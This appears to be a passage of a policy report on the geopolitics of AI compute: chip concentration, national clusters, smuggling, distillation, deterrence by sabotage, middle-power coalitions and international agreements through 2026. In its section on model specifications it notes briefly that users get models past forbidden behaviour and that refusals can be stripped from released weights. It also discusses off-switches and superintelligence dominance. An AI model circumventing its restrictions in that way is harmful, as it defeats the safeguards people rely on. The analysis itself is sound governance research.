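Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes for itself. Less than a fifth has gone to everyone else. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, says the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker models.

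A country can host chips it doesn't own. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, therefore ask how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips. They counted the sites of nine cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 sites had AI chips. These were in 33 countries, nine of which had only hardware suited to running finished models. The only host in South America was Brazil, and the only one in Africa was South Africa.

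Ownership of AI sites is much more concentrated than their location. The United States hosted 26 of the 132 sites, but American companies ran 87 AI sites worldwide, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. At least about 60 of those were therefore abroad. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had sites run by their own companies. The census left out small local providers, which probably makes some countries look more dependent than they are.

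Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, found a similar pattern in 775 data centre projects outside the United States, using public information up to 2024. American companies ran 18% of the projects but 48% by value. Domestic companies ran 11% by value and Chinese companies 5%, though the Chinese figure is probably too low. The remaining 36% had no identifiable operator. Excluding these projects, the American share by value is about three-quarters.

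### The case that it does

Members of an agreement have to trust every state that could break it. In the earlier example with a 50% risk of losing control, a state had to be about 69% confident in its rival's restraint before it would hold back too. If that state instead has seven rivals, each 95% likely to comply independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is about 70%, which is just enough. With eight rivals the chance falls to 66%, and the state races. Only states that could build a superintelligence count as rivals here, but a state that keeps adding data centres may eventually become one.

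New data centres also create more owners who would lose money from a limit. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost its owner more than $500 million. An owner facing a year's pause would have a similar reason to lobby against it. A limit that stopped large training runs but let owners keep selling access to existing models would cost them much less, so the design of the limit affects how many owners would oppose it.

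In Taiwan, the chip industry's interests slowed the government's move towards export restrictions but did not stop it. In June 2026 Taiwan's leaders were uneasy about restricting the industry that had given the island the world's fifth-largest stock market, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). Unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were not then a crime. *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December the government was investigating with the United States how AI servers reached China through third countries, and was considering wider controls. A country that did not depend on the United States for its defence, as Taiwan does, might have resisted for longer.

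More suppliers would make an agreement harder to enforce, because a state that lost its American chips could buy others. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 positions and records who holds them in 47 countries and territories. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions, but only one of those nine activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while foreign and local companies carry out four in Vietnam. Hosting a supplier's headquarters or factory is not enough to give a government control over it, so closing off one supplier might require cooperation between the governments of both places.

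### How big is a national cluster?

Most national clusters are small compared with those of the leading companies. Training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to outside estimates. At the working speed used earlier for the draft treaty's limits, that would take 140 million hours on one H100. The table shows how long the same training would take on some national resources if every chip were an H100.

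| Resource | Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's ceiling | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶, the estimate for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 2 days | Almost 3 years |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | 12 hours | 8 months |
| India's subsidised processors | 38,000 | 7 hours | 5 months |
| QAI, Qatar | Up to 100,000 by the end of 2028 | 3 hours | 2 months |

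The figure for India overstates its capacity, because its processors are of different types, are spread across many sites and serve many customers at once. The figure for Qatar understates its capacity, because it will receive newer chips that are each more powerful than an H100. The newest frontier models have probably used more compute than Grok 4, but their developers rarely disclose how much. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler et al., 2026) calls for a law requiring companies to publish how much compute they use for these models.

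Whether national capacity makes joint restraint harder depends a good deal on how high the compute limit is set. Britain's machine would need permanent monitoring under the draft's limit of 10²⁴, because it could exceed that limit in a weekend. It would take about six years to exceed the 10²⁷ limit that Aguirre and Miotti have each proposed, so inspectors could largely ignore it. The higher limit would be compatible with nearly all of today's national programmes. Qatar is the main exception in the table, and it reached that scale with American permission.

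This margin will shrink if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three every year. Isambard-AI could then train a model as good as Grok 4 in about six weeks by the middle of 2028. That would hardly matter without an agreement, because the best models would have improved too. But a cap would slow their improvement, and models trained on national clusters would catch up. A cap that was initially compatible with national programmes might therefore need to become stricter just as those programmes were becoming useful.

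For now, the leaders in AI compute are pulling further ahead. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the compute sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, so if a state buys one cluster and stops, its share of global compute shrinks quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that in June 2026 Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less compute than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly reported major sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that even China's flagship site in Horinger has less than a tenth of the compute of the largest American site.

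Cheap electricity won't necessarily spread compute more evenly between countries. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) modelled 85 countries for the World Bank and found that the cost of producing compute differs between them by only 12–20%, because chips are the main expense and cost about the same everywhere. Buyers' doubts about a country's laws or finances can cancel out a cost advantage of that size. Forecasts of who will own compute are guesses, but Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives the United States more than two-thirds of the world's total in 2031, China about 15%, Europe 5% and all other countries 11%.

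### Chip supply as a point of control

National programmes mostly buy their chips from the same few companies, so a group of governments that controlled those companies could limit every programme at once. For the leading AI chips, TSMC makes the processor wafers and does the advanced packaging that Epoch AI tracks. Projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" accounted for about 15% of its AI sales in 2025, and Epoch AI notes that companies, rather than states, seem to own most of them.

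China is the only country that might soon offer an alternative to American AI chips, and it has few to spare. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. In September Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026). Governments that want to stop relying on American suppliers therefore cannot yet switch to Chinese ones.

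Data centre operators are another possible point of control. Richardson and colleagues point out that a state may regulate its own companies abroad, so the United States could require an American operator in Jakarta, for example, to keep records of large training runs or refuse to host them. Such rules would cover chips already in use, whereas export controls work mainly at the moment of sale.

Smugglers evade these controls, however. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about 120 times the size of Isambard-AI and roughly a third of China's compute. The true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports a discrepancy that may reflect smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and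 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which a count by territory misses. In October, the Russian technology site ServerNews reported a forecast that the computing power they access remotely would grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That report came before November's US rule, which aims to stop much of this access.

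Leaks on this scale would be a serious problem for a low ceiling but a smaller one for a high ceiling, since smuggled chips scattered over many sites are hard to use for one huge training run. Politics may threaten control of the chip supply more than smuggling does. Each time Washington uses that control for its own purposes, other governments have another reason to pay for a way around it. They would have less reason to do so if they saw the control as a shared safeguard, with rules they had helped to write.

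### Does capacity help states to negotiate?

Expertise in testing AI models helps a government judge proposed limits on AI as well as AI products. García-Herrero and Dutta add that pooling compute makes states' promises and threats credible, because whoever controls the compute can ignore rules made by states that have no alternative. For example, a European Union threat to ban an American model unless its developer admitted inspectors would be more credible if European hospitals had another model to use.

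The need for expertise in negotiations is a good argument for some national AI capacity, but not for a lot of it. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 and Kimi K3 without training a frontier model. A country that wants this expertise could hire testers and buy a modest cluster without alarming other countries. Its engineers would learn more by building a frontier model, but the country would then have an interest in protecting that model in the negotiations.

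### Open weights and distillation

Limits on compute work best if a state needs a lot of compute to get a capable model, but it doesn't need much if someone else has published one. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 700 gigabytes of memory, and 16 H100s have 1,280. A state could therefore run it on a cluster small enough to escape the draft treaty's declaration rules, without paying to train it.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is another way to spread ability. A developer that also has the stronger model's weights can train the weaker model to match the probabilities the stronger one gives to each possible next word, so the weaker model learns more from each answer.

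DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had retrained an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's own models. The retrained model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition for American school pupils, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same model by trial and error instead. If the examples averaged 5,000 word fragments and DeepSeek went through them twice, the retraining took about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations (6 × 32 billion × 8 billion). The draft would let anyone do this kind of retraining without asking permission.

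But training the original Alibaba model had taken about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the draft's ceiling, and DeepSeek's stronger model had also required a lot of compute. Distillation lets a follower use much less compute than the leader did, but it doesn't let the follower overtake the leader.

A cap on compute would therefore do much more to limit how good the best model is than to limit how many people have one nearly as good. Copies would be fairly safe if the cap were low enough to keep the strongest models safe, but it would do little to stop others from copying a dangerous model that already existed when it took effect. Governments would also need rules on publishing weights and on selling a model's answers in bulk.

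Such rules would hit middle powers hard, because open-weight models are their cheapest source of independence. Macron's idea of a shared open frontier model runs into the same problem, since any state, including those outside the agreement, could train its own models on the shared model's outputs. A compromise might forbid open models only above some level of tested ability, with the limit set high enough to allow models that can do most government work.

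### Do governments that want sovereignty worry about shared risks?

National AI capacity would be less of an obstacle to joint restraint if the governments building it were keen on restraint. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, followed a June 2026 discussion of the issue that Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment held with experts from companies, universities and civil society. It concludes that debates about AI sovereignty rarely focus on large shared dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, engineered diseases or out-of-control AI agents. Middle powers and emerging economies worry more about depending on foreigners, about who will profit from their data, and about whether they will keep access to AI at all.

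Most foreign reactions to the withdrawal of Fable 5 were about the American "kill switch" rather than the model's dangers. The workshop was held on 17 June, five days after the order, so the shock may have influenced the discussion. The memo also reports the views of experts and is not a survey of governments. Still, those views fit what European leaders said that month.

The memo suggests that priorities could change if powerful models became widely available and caused serious harm across borders, for example by disabling power grids. It also describes a possible bargain in which the United States guarantees access to frontier AI in return for safety and security commitments. Few governments currently trust American guarantees, and those without minerals, energy, data or a large market would have little to offer. But the bargain would favor restraint in one respect, because a state with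 secure access has less need to build a frontier model itself.

### A model of strategic competition

Clancy and Naugle use a system-dynamics model to examine how national programmes might feed an arms race. The model is a diagram in which arrows, some of them forming loops, show how a change in one quantity pushes another up or down. In the model, growing demand for AI reveals a shortage of chips, electricity, water or skilled staff, and the government invests to fill the gap. The new capacity arrives after a delay and encourages more demand, until another shortage stops the growth, such as a lack of power stations in a country with plenty of chips.

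Another feedback loop connects two rivals. If a government starts to judge its AI against an adversary's, it sees the adversary's growth as a threat and invests more, which in turn threatens the adversary. Either side may also try to damage the other's capacity. Clancy and Naugle mention Iran's attack on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

A diagram like this can show that a loop is possible and where someone might interrupt it. Because it has no numbers and Clancy and Naugle have not yet turned it into a simulation, it cannot show how fast the loop would run or whether shortages would stop it first. They also assume that AI will become an instrument of national power and that states will compete over it, so the model is not evidence for either assumption. The levers in the diagram strengthen a country's own AI or weaken its adversary's, and do not include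 an agreement to hold back.

The model helps separate harmless programmes from dangerous ones. Its arms race begins when governments start comparing themselves with rivals, and India can build a Telugu chatbot without thinking about what China is building. The difference is harder to see when the health ministry and the army use the same cluster. Publishing what a national cluster is for, and letting outsiders check, could keep a harmless programme from looking dangerous.

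### Could states build AI together?

A joint project might give several states AI capacity while leaving fewer sites to inspect and fewer parties to persuade. In *Collective stewardship as the path for AI sovereignty*, published by GovInsider, Vivek Agarwal of the Tony Blair Institute describes a ladder that rises from sabotage and competition, through crisis hotlines and then cooperation, to joint building at the top. Under cooperation, states share safety rules but keep their own AI. Partners who build together without common limits, however, may still be racing against other states.

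Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies pool their energy, money and supply chains to stay ahead of authoritarian states, partly because they think an AI race led by such states would bring a higher risk of accidents. China would presumably respond to a stronger opponent by speeding up its own AI development.

A project by middle powers alone would add another team to the race. In the 2013 race model, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% when enmity is at its highest and teams know nothing about one another's abilities. That assumes the third team is as likely to win as the others, which no group of middle powers is today. The project would also do less harm if its members were on good terms with one of the leaders, since lower enmity makes every team more careful. But if it came close to the frontier and published its model weights, it could help every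 other team.

The project's founders could reduce the danger by committing it to restraint. They could promise never to train a model beyond the level others had already reached, require several governments to approve each large training run, and invite American and Chinese inspectors before any treaty required it, which would also give the inspectors practice. Members might abandon these commitments under pressure, but their partners would know.

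A single worldwide project would avoid adding another competitor to the AI race. In 2023 Miotti and two colleagues proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation allowed to build the most advanced AI. The United States and China would have to hand over their leading work to it. In 1946 the United States proposed a similar authority to run the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working.

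A smaller nuclear project had more success. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to enrich uranium together through a company, Urenco. They wanted fuel for their power stations without relying on the United States, and shared control helped reassure other countries that West Germany would not make a bomb. Urenco still supplies fuel, and Germany has never built a bomb. But in the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan needed years to turn the designs into working machines, whereas a stolen AI model would work as soon as the thief had enough chips to run it.

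## How could other states protect themselves from a country that leads?

Even a superintelligence under perfect human control could let its owner override every other government. Scholars call today's international system anarchy because no authority stands above states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a decisive advantage in AI could replace this anarchy with a hierarchy. Other states would want a believable promise that the leader will leave them alone, or some way to stop it if it doesn't.

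### The cryptography announcement

A mild version of this problem arose in December 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Banks, hospitals and foreign ministries rely on cryptography to keep their data secret. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic 2026) that the flaws were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods.

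AI companies began talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, in the summer, according to an Axios report summarised in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026). The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

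The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when American agencies said that they affected systems "currently in use" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). Britain, one of America's closest intelligence partners, learned of them from Washington through classified channels. A senior British cyber security official confirmed that the discovery was valid, but said that it was "for NSA" to answer who had made it and why the details were secret (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). German authorities may bring forward their deadlines for adopting the new standards (Claessens (2026), in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*). European officials fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies as the final judge of Europe's security (Clark and Roussi (2026), in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity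 apparatus*).

Washington issued a public warning, which a government intent on reading every foreign ministry's messages would not have done. It did not name the weak algorithms, but naming them would also have helped attackers. Other countries still have to take a lot on trust. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, while Britain still gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Britain's deadline may be safe, but a hospital manager in Leeds cannot check that.

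American agencies have a formal process for weighing secrecy against public safety when they learn of such flaws. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, considers the process biased, and foreign governments have no vote in it anyway. A superintelligence might find flaws like these every week, and its owner would decide each time whom to tell.

### Promising not to trample

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not abuse a decisive advantage in AI. They define "trampling" as using such an advantage to undermine another country's survival. They use "restraint" to mean that the United States would still build the AI but promise not to trample anyone with it, which is a weaker commitment than limiting development.

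The promise is meant to benefit the United States too, because a country that expects to be dominated may attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest point out that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even though this reduced its ability to win a war.

It is uncertain whether a decisive advantage is even technically possible, and adversaries will probably be unsure too, which makes them easier to reassure. As a hypothetical example, suppose Beijing considers being trampled by the United States five times as bad as a war to prevent it. It would then attack if it put the chance of being trampled above 20%. If Beijing sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then trample China, the overall chance is 12.5%,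 so Beijing waits. If it became certain of the first two, the chance would rise to 50%, and American promises would have to bring it below 20% to prevent a war.

A state can make ordinary diplomatic promises without giving anything up, so Patell and Guest look for more convincing ones. In their model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. The leading state sends a signal, and its rival decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the leading state gets its advantage and chooses whether to use it.

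Spending money up front to show good intentions doesn't work in this model. An aggressive leader would spend the same amount, because it has even more to gain from being left alone. A penalty for breaking the promise can work only if it is at least as large as the gains from domination. If an aggressive leader gains 100 from domination and loses 30 from a ruined reputation, it is still 70 ahead.

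A state that dominated the world would also care less about its reputation, so the penalty for breaking its promise might shrink just when other states needed it. And the president who makes the promise may no longer be in office when the country gets superintelligence.

### Model specifications and hardware limits

One proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. An AI trained to follow this clause might refuse to help an American general shut down Brazil's power grid. The leading country's government could make the clause harder to drop by requiring a public process for changing it, auditing any model that lacked it, and limiting that model to very few users.

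Another approach is to build chips that enforce limits on what an AI system can do. A system might be excellent at medicine and engineering but unable to carry out devastating cyberattacks. Such chips are still some years away. Even with them, a system could contribute to general research, and people could turn the results into weapons.

Patell and Guest also suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes. Presidents have sometimes ordered limited attacks without asking Congress and reported them within 48 hours. The wording of any new law would matter, because an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and last only hours. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week.

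### Could anyone believe the promise?

A clause in a model specification works only if training makes the model follow it, and users regularly get models to do things their developers forbade. Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its refusals cheaply. China would therefore need evidence that nobody had altered the model since the last check, and that the United States had no secret model without the clause. Getting the second kind of evidence would again require a search for hidden data centres. Even a model that obeyed the clause might help to build a successor that lacks it.

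A guarantee that nobody could reverse would be much more convincing, but it would conflict with human control. Suppose a badly written clause led an AI system to treat help for an invaded ally as an attack on the invader's sovereignty. If the clause were permanent, the system's operators could not correct it. But making the AI easier for Americans to correct also makes its principles less reassuring to China. Patell and Guest recognise that people may need to change an AI system's goals to prevent accidents, and that the technology for locking in good principles could also lock in bad ones.

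Escrow avoids this conflict because it leaves the AI unchanged and gives another country control of something valuable. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it trampled anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The November deal with Qatar, under which American companies will run chips there, is a little like this. But the United States has most of the world's compute, so losing those chips would do it little harm, and a state powerful enough to trample China could probably take its chips back from Qatar.

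More unusual proposals include weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, and switches that cut the power to military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. Each side would have reason to push for sensors it secretly knew how to fool. The nearest precedent for an automatic response is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and Germany triggered this mechanism in 2025, but Russia and China rejected the result.

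Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree today to give up its sovereignty in such a fundamental way. Their more ordinary measures could still calm a government that was worried but unsure, though probably not one that was convinced America both could and wanted to trample it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that does not believe the promise could threaten to sabotage the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta.

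Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, summarises the reasoning behind deterrence. Great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds a superintelligence alone, so they will use force to prevent it. They might begin with spying and cyberattacks and end with missile strikes on data centres and power stations. A government that expects this has little reason to race to build a superintelligence, because its rivals would stop it before it succeeded.

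Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect some form of deterrence through threats of sabotage to emerge without a treaty, but they want governments to make it more stable. States would tell one another in advance what would provoke sabotage, deliberately keep their data centres vulnerable and perhaps install off-switches under joint control. Rivals could then advance at a similar pace.

Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it has begun, and a large missile launch is hard to miss. MAIM has to work before the superintelligence exists, so a state must know how close its rival is, which is difficult even for the rival's own engineers to judge. An important advance can also stay out of public view for months, as the cryptography findings did while the companies discussed them with the NSA before the December announcement.

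Spies might have found out sooner. Constantin cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. This is bad for the companies, but under MAIM it helps, because a rival that can see their work is less likely to attack on a false alarm. The companies have now tightened security around their most capable models, for good reasons, but this will make it harder for China to judge American progress.

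Sabotage might also achieve less than its planners hope. A missile can destroy a data centre, but the developer may have copies of the model elsewhere and researchers who remember how they built it. The attacker would gain some time and would have to be ready to attack again.

The main objection here is that MAIM defends one state's sovereignty by violating another's. Lawyers disagree about minor hacking, but a missile strike on a data centre is plainly a use of force. Supporters can answer that the targeted project threatened the attacker's sovereignty first. But if suspicion is enough to justify an attack, no country's data centres are safe, even if the country is only building ordinary AI products such as chatbots.

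Attacking a leading country's data centres could also start a much larger war. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq and Syria, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first bomb test in 1964 and decided against it. An attack on data centres in Virginia would be more dangerous still, and other countries may not believe a threat that is so risky to carry out. MIRI's *Summary* of the November 2025 draft treaty says that states may take military action against superintelligence projects, and presents the treaty as a way to avoid it.

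### Giving every member an off-switch

MAIM does little to protect a state like Portugal, which could not sabotage an American or Chinese project. A "multi-sovereign" extension of MAIM would give smaller states a share in deterrence. Under this plan, an international organisation would hold most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure facilities and develop AI there. It would start with streamlined decision-making, like the European Coal and Steel Community, which put French and West German heavy industry under a common authority in 1952.

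The organisation could stop a dangerous project by cutting off its compute. Member states could also stop one themselves, normally through collective off-switches and in extreme cases by acting alone. They would have this power partly in case the organisation itself tried to dominate them. France, Britain and the European Union could start the coalition without waiting for the United States or China, and announce roughly what would make them intervene.

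Putting the compute in a few places would make cheating easier to detect than under ordinary MAIM, but it would be hard to decide how many members it should take to stop a project. If each of 20 members could stop one alone, and each had a 2% chance per year of doing so by mistake or as blackmail, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about one in three (1 − 0.98²⁰). If it took ten members acting together, this would rarely happen, but a leader could protect its project by winning over 11 of the 20.

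The United States and China would also have to move their best hardware into the shared sites. Until they did, the founders would have to rely on threats. A European threat to sabotage an American data centre has all the problems of MAIM, and Europe would be threatening the country that supplies most of its AI and much of its defence.

### A coalition of middle powers

States that cannot credibly threaten sabotage might still use trade. In 2025, ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture published a plan for middle powers to prevent superintelligence without the superpowers' initial consent. The plan describes the middle powers' current position as a "vassal's wager", which means allying with a superpower and hoping it will respect their sovereignty after it wins.

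The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union and India together would narrowly qualify. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. If an outsider's research crossed agreed red lines, members would respond with tighter export controls, then sanctions, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence that goes well beyond existing law.

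Members of the coalition would act together so that a superpower could not single one out for retaliation. The planners hope that as the coalition grew, staying outside would become such a disadvantage that even the superpowers would join.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls the plan honest about what would be needed but politically impossible, an "all-in strategy with no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". For example, much of the coalition's power would come from the chip-printing machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Washington could offer the Dutch guaranteed access to frontier AI if they left the coalition, and threaten to withhold the light sources that ASML makes in California if they stayed. Losing the Netherlands alone would seriously damage the coalition.

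Leicht also thinks no American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, and that openly trying to force it makes Americans more hostile to treaties they might otherwise have accepted. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) summarises his wider view that the urge for sovereignty is a miscalibrated reflex that leaves these countries on a "permanent periphery".

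The plan's supporters concede that the United States could press members one at a time, and suggest heavy penalties for leaving. They also say the coalition would hold only if its governments were deeply convinced of the danger. A prime minister would be hard to bribe if she thought that even a controlled American superintelligence would end her country's independence. Few leaders seem to think this today, so Leicht is probably right about a coalition formed now.

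Sanctions might also work too slowly. If the Netherlands stopped selling chip-making machines, the chips already in American data centres would keep working for years. A president who expected to have a superintelligence in two years might accept a severe recession to get it. Supporters hope sanctions would at least slow the project and give members time to prepare a military deterrent, but that deterrent would bring back the dangers of MAIM.

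But Leicht says that middle powers with important positions in the chip supply chain have real leverage, and that they might use it in desperation even though it would be "economically suicidal". This gives Washington some reason not to make them desperate.

Other plans ask members for smaller sacrifices. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, suggests that middle powers trade their part in chip production for secure access to frontier AI, and that kill switches on American data centres could enforce the deal. It advises them to build factories, robots and batteries, which powerful AI would make more valuable, rather than their own frontier models, and advises those with nuclear weapons to keep them. Forethought would also like any superintelligence to refuse to crush middle powers, much as Patell and Guest propose. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted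 minilateral coalitions*, prefers small groups of countries that trust one another and have complementary strengths.

Members of these groups could benefit from the start, so they would have less reason to leave. But they would have much less power over whether anyone built a superintelligence. Their influence might not last either, because a superintelligence could help its owner learn to make Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips at home. If middle powers want inspection rights or a say in American model specifications, they should probably ask while the United States still needs their factories.

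## What have governments agreed so far?

No government has yet signed an agreement that limits how capable an AI system may become. Governments have mostly agreed to hold meetings, publish reports and develop common ways of testing AI. The table compares the main agreements since August 2025.

| Agreement | Who joined | What they agreed to | Who can check | AI covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (August 2025) | All UN members, though the United States later opposed the panel | A yearly report and a yearly meeting | Nobody | Non-military AI in general |
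| Delhi Declaration (February 2026) | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Voluntary projects | Nobody | AI in general |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | 20 countries and the European Commission | Nothing binding, but it asks for mandatory tests and common standards | Nobody yet, though it suggests a new institution | Frontier models |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | The United States and China | Talks, and a way to warn each other | Nobody | AI in general |
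| Paris declaration (November 2026) | Six governments and ten companies | Shared testing methods and respect for national safety standards | National authorities and independent evaluators | Frontier models, including loss of control |
| Shenzhen understanding (November 2026) | The United States and, by the American account, China | Human involvement in military decisions | Nobody | Military AI |

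### The Delhi Declaration

More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Delhi Declaration at the end of the New Delhi summit. It describes voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of tools for making AI trustworthy and a charter on spreading access to AI. It mentions respect for national sovereignty but does not cover frontier AI.

The first summit in the series had produced a bolder text, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. In it, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and mentioned problems of control. The declaration was not binding. Just over two years later, the widest agreement that both the United States and China would sign avoided the subject of these dangers.

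The United States signed the Delhi text, which was a change from the Paris summit in February 2025. ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* reports that the United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement, while 60 countries and organisations did, including China, India and the European Union. Britain complained that the statement did not go far enough on national security. The Delhi text probably won American support partly because it asked so little of American companies.

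### The United Nations bodies

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report annually on the risks and benefits of AI. The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of governments, companies and researchers. The panel may not tell governments what to do, and neither body covers military AI or can inspect laboratories.

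No state forced a vote on creating them. But when the UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American delegate called the panel an overreach. The vote shows why Washington dislikes a forum that gives every state one vote, where the United States can be easily outvoted despite leading the world in AI.

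A panel with no powers can still influence governments. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments signed the climate convention two years later. In the earlier model of an AI race, the less worried government in effect decided for both, so scientists trusted by both the American and Chinese governments could do a lot to make an agreement possible. The American vote suggests that this panel does not have that trust yet.

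### The Call for Control

The most ambitious text so far is the "Call for Control", which leaders published on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the names of the first 22 signatories, who came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are in Europe, and the others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. (Some reports say 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.)

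The leaders asked for three things:

1. Companies should publish how they keep their models safe, test every model before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

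The third request comes closer to addressing superintelligence than anything else governments signed in 2026, because it treats some levels of capability as a concern for every country. But the leaders did not say where the thresholds should be, and crossing one would lead only to a meeting. They also made no commitments themselves, so testing would become mandatory only if a government passed a law.

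The request for shared incident reports would be easier to carry out. Australia also had a new reason to want them, because OpenAI had told the Australian government only 11 days earlier about the June break-in at the Medicare portal.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some of them may have objected more to this text than to the idea behind it. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. France had its own text seven weeks later.

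### The Paris declaration

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration on 9 November with ten companies and four civil society groups. All of these governments except France had already signed the Call. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so two of the leading American developers joined an agreement that their own government did not sign. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers were not among the first signatories.

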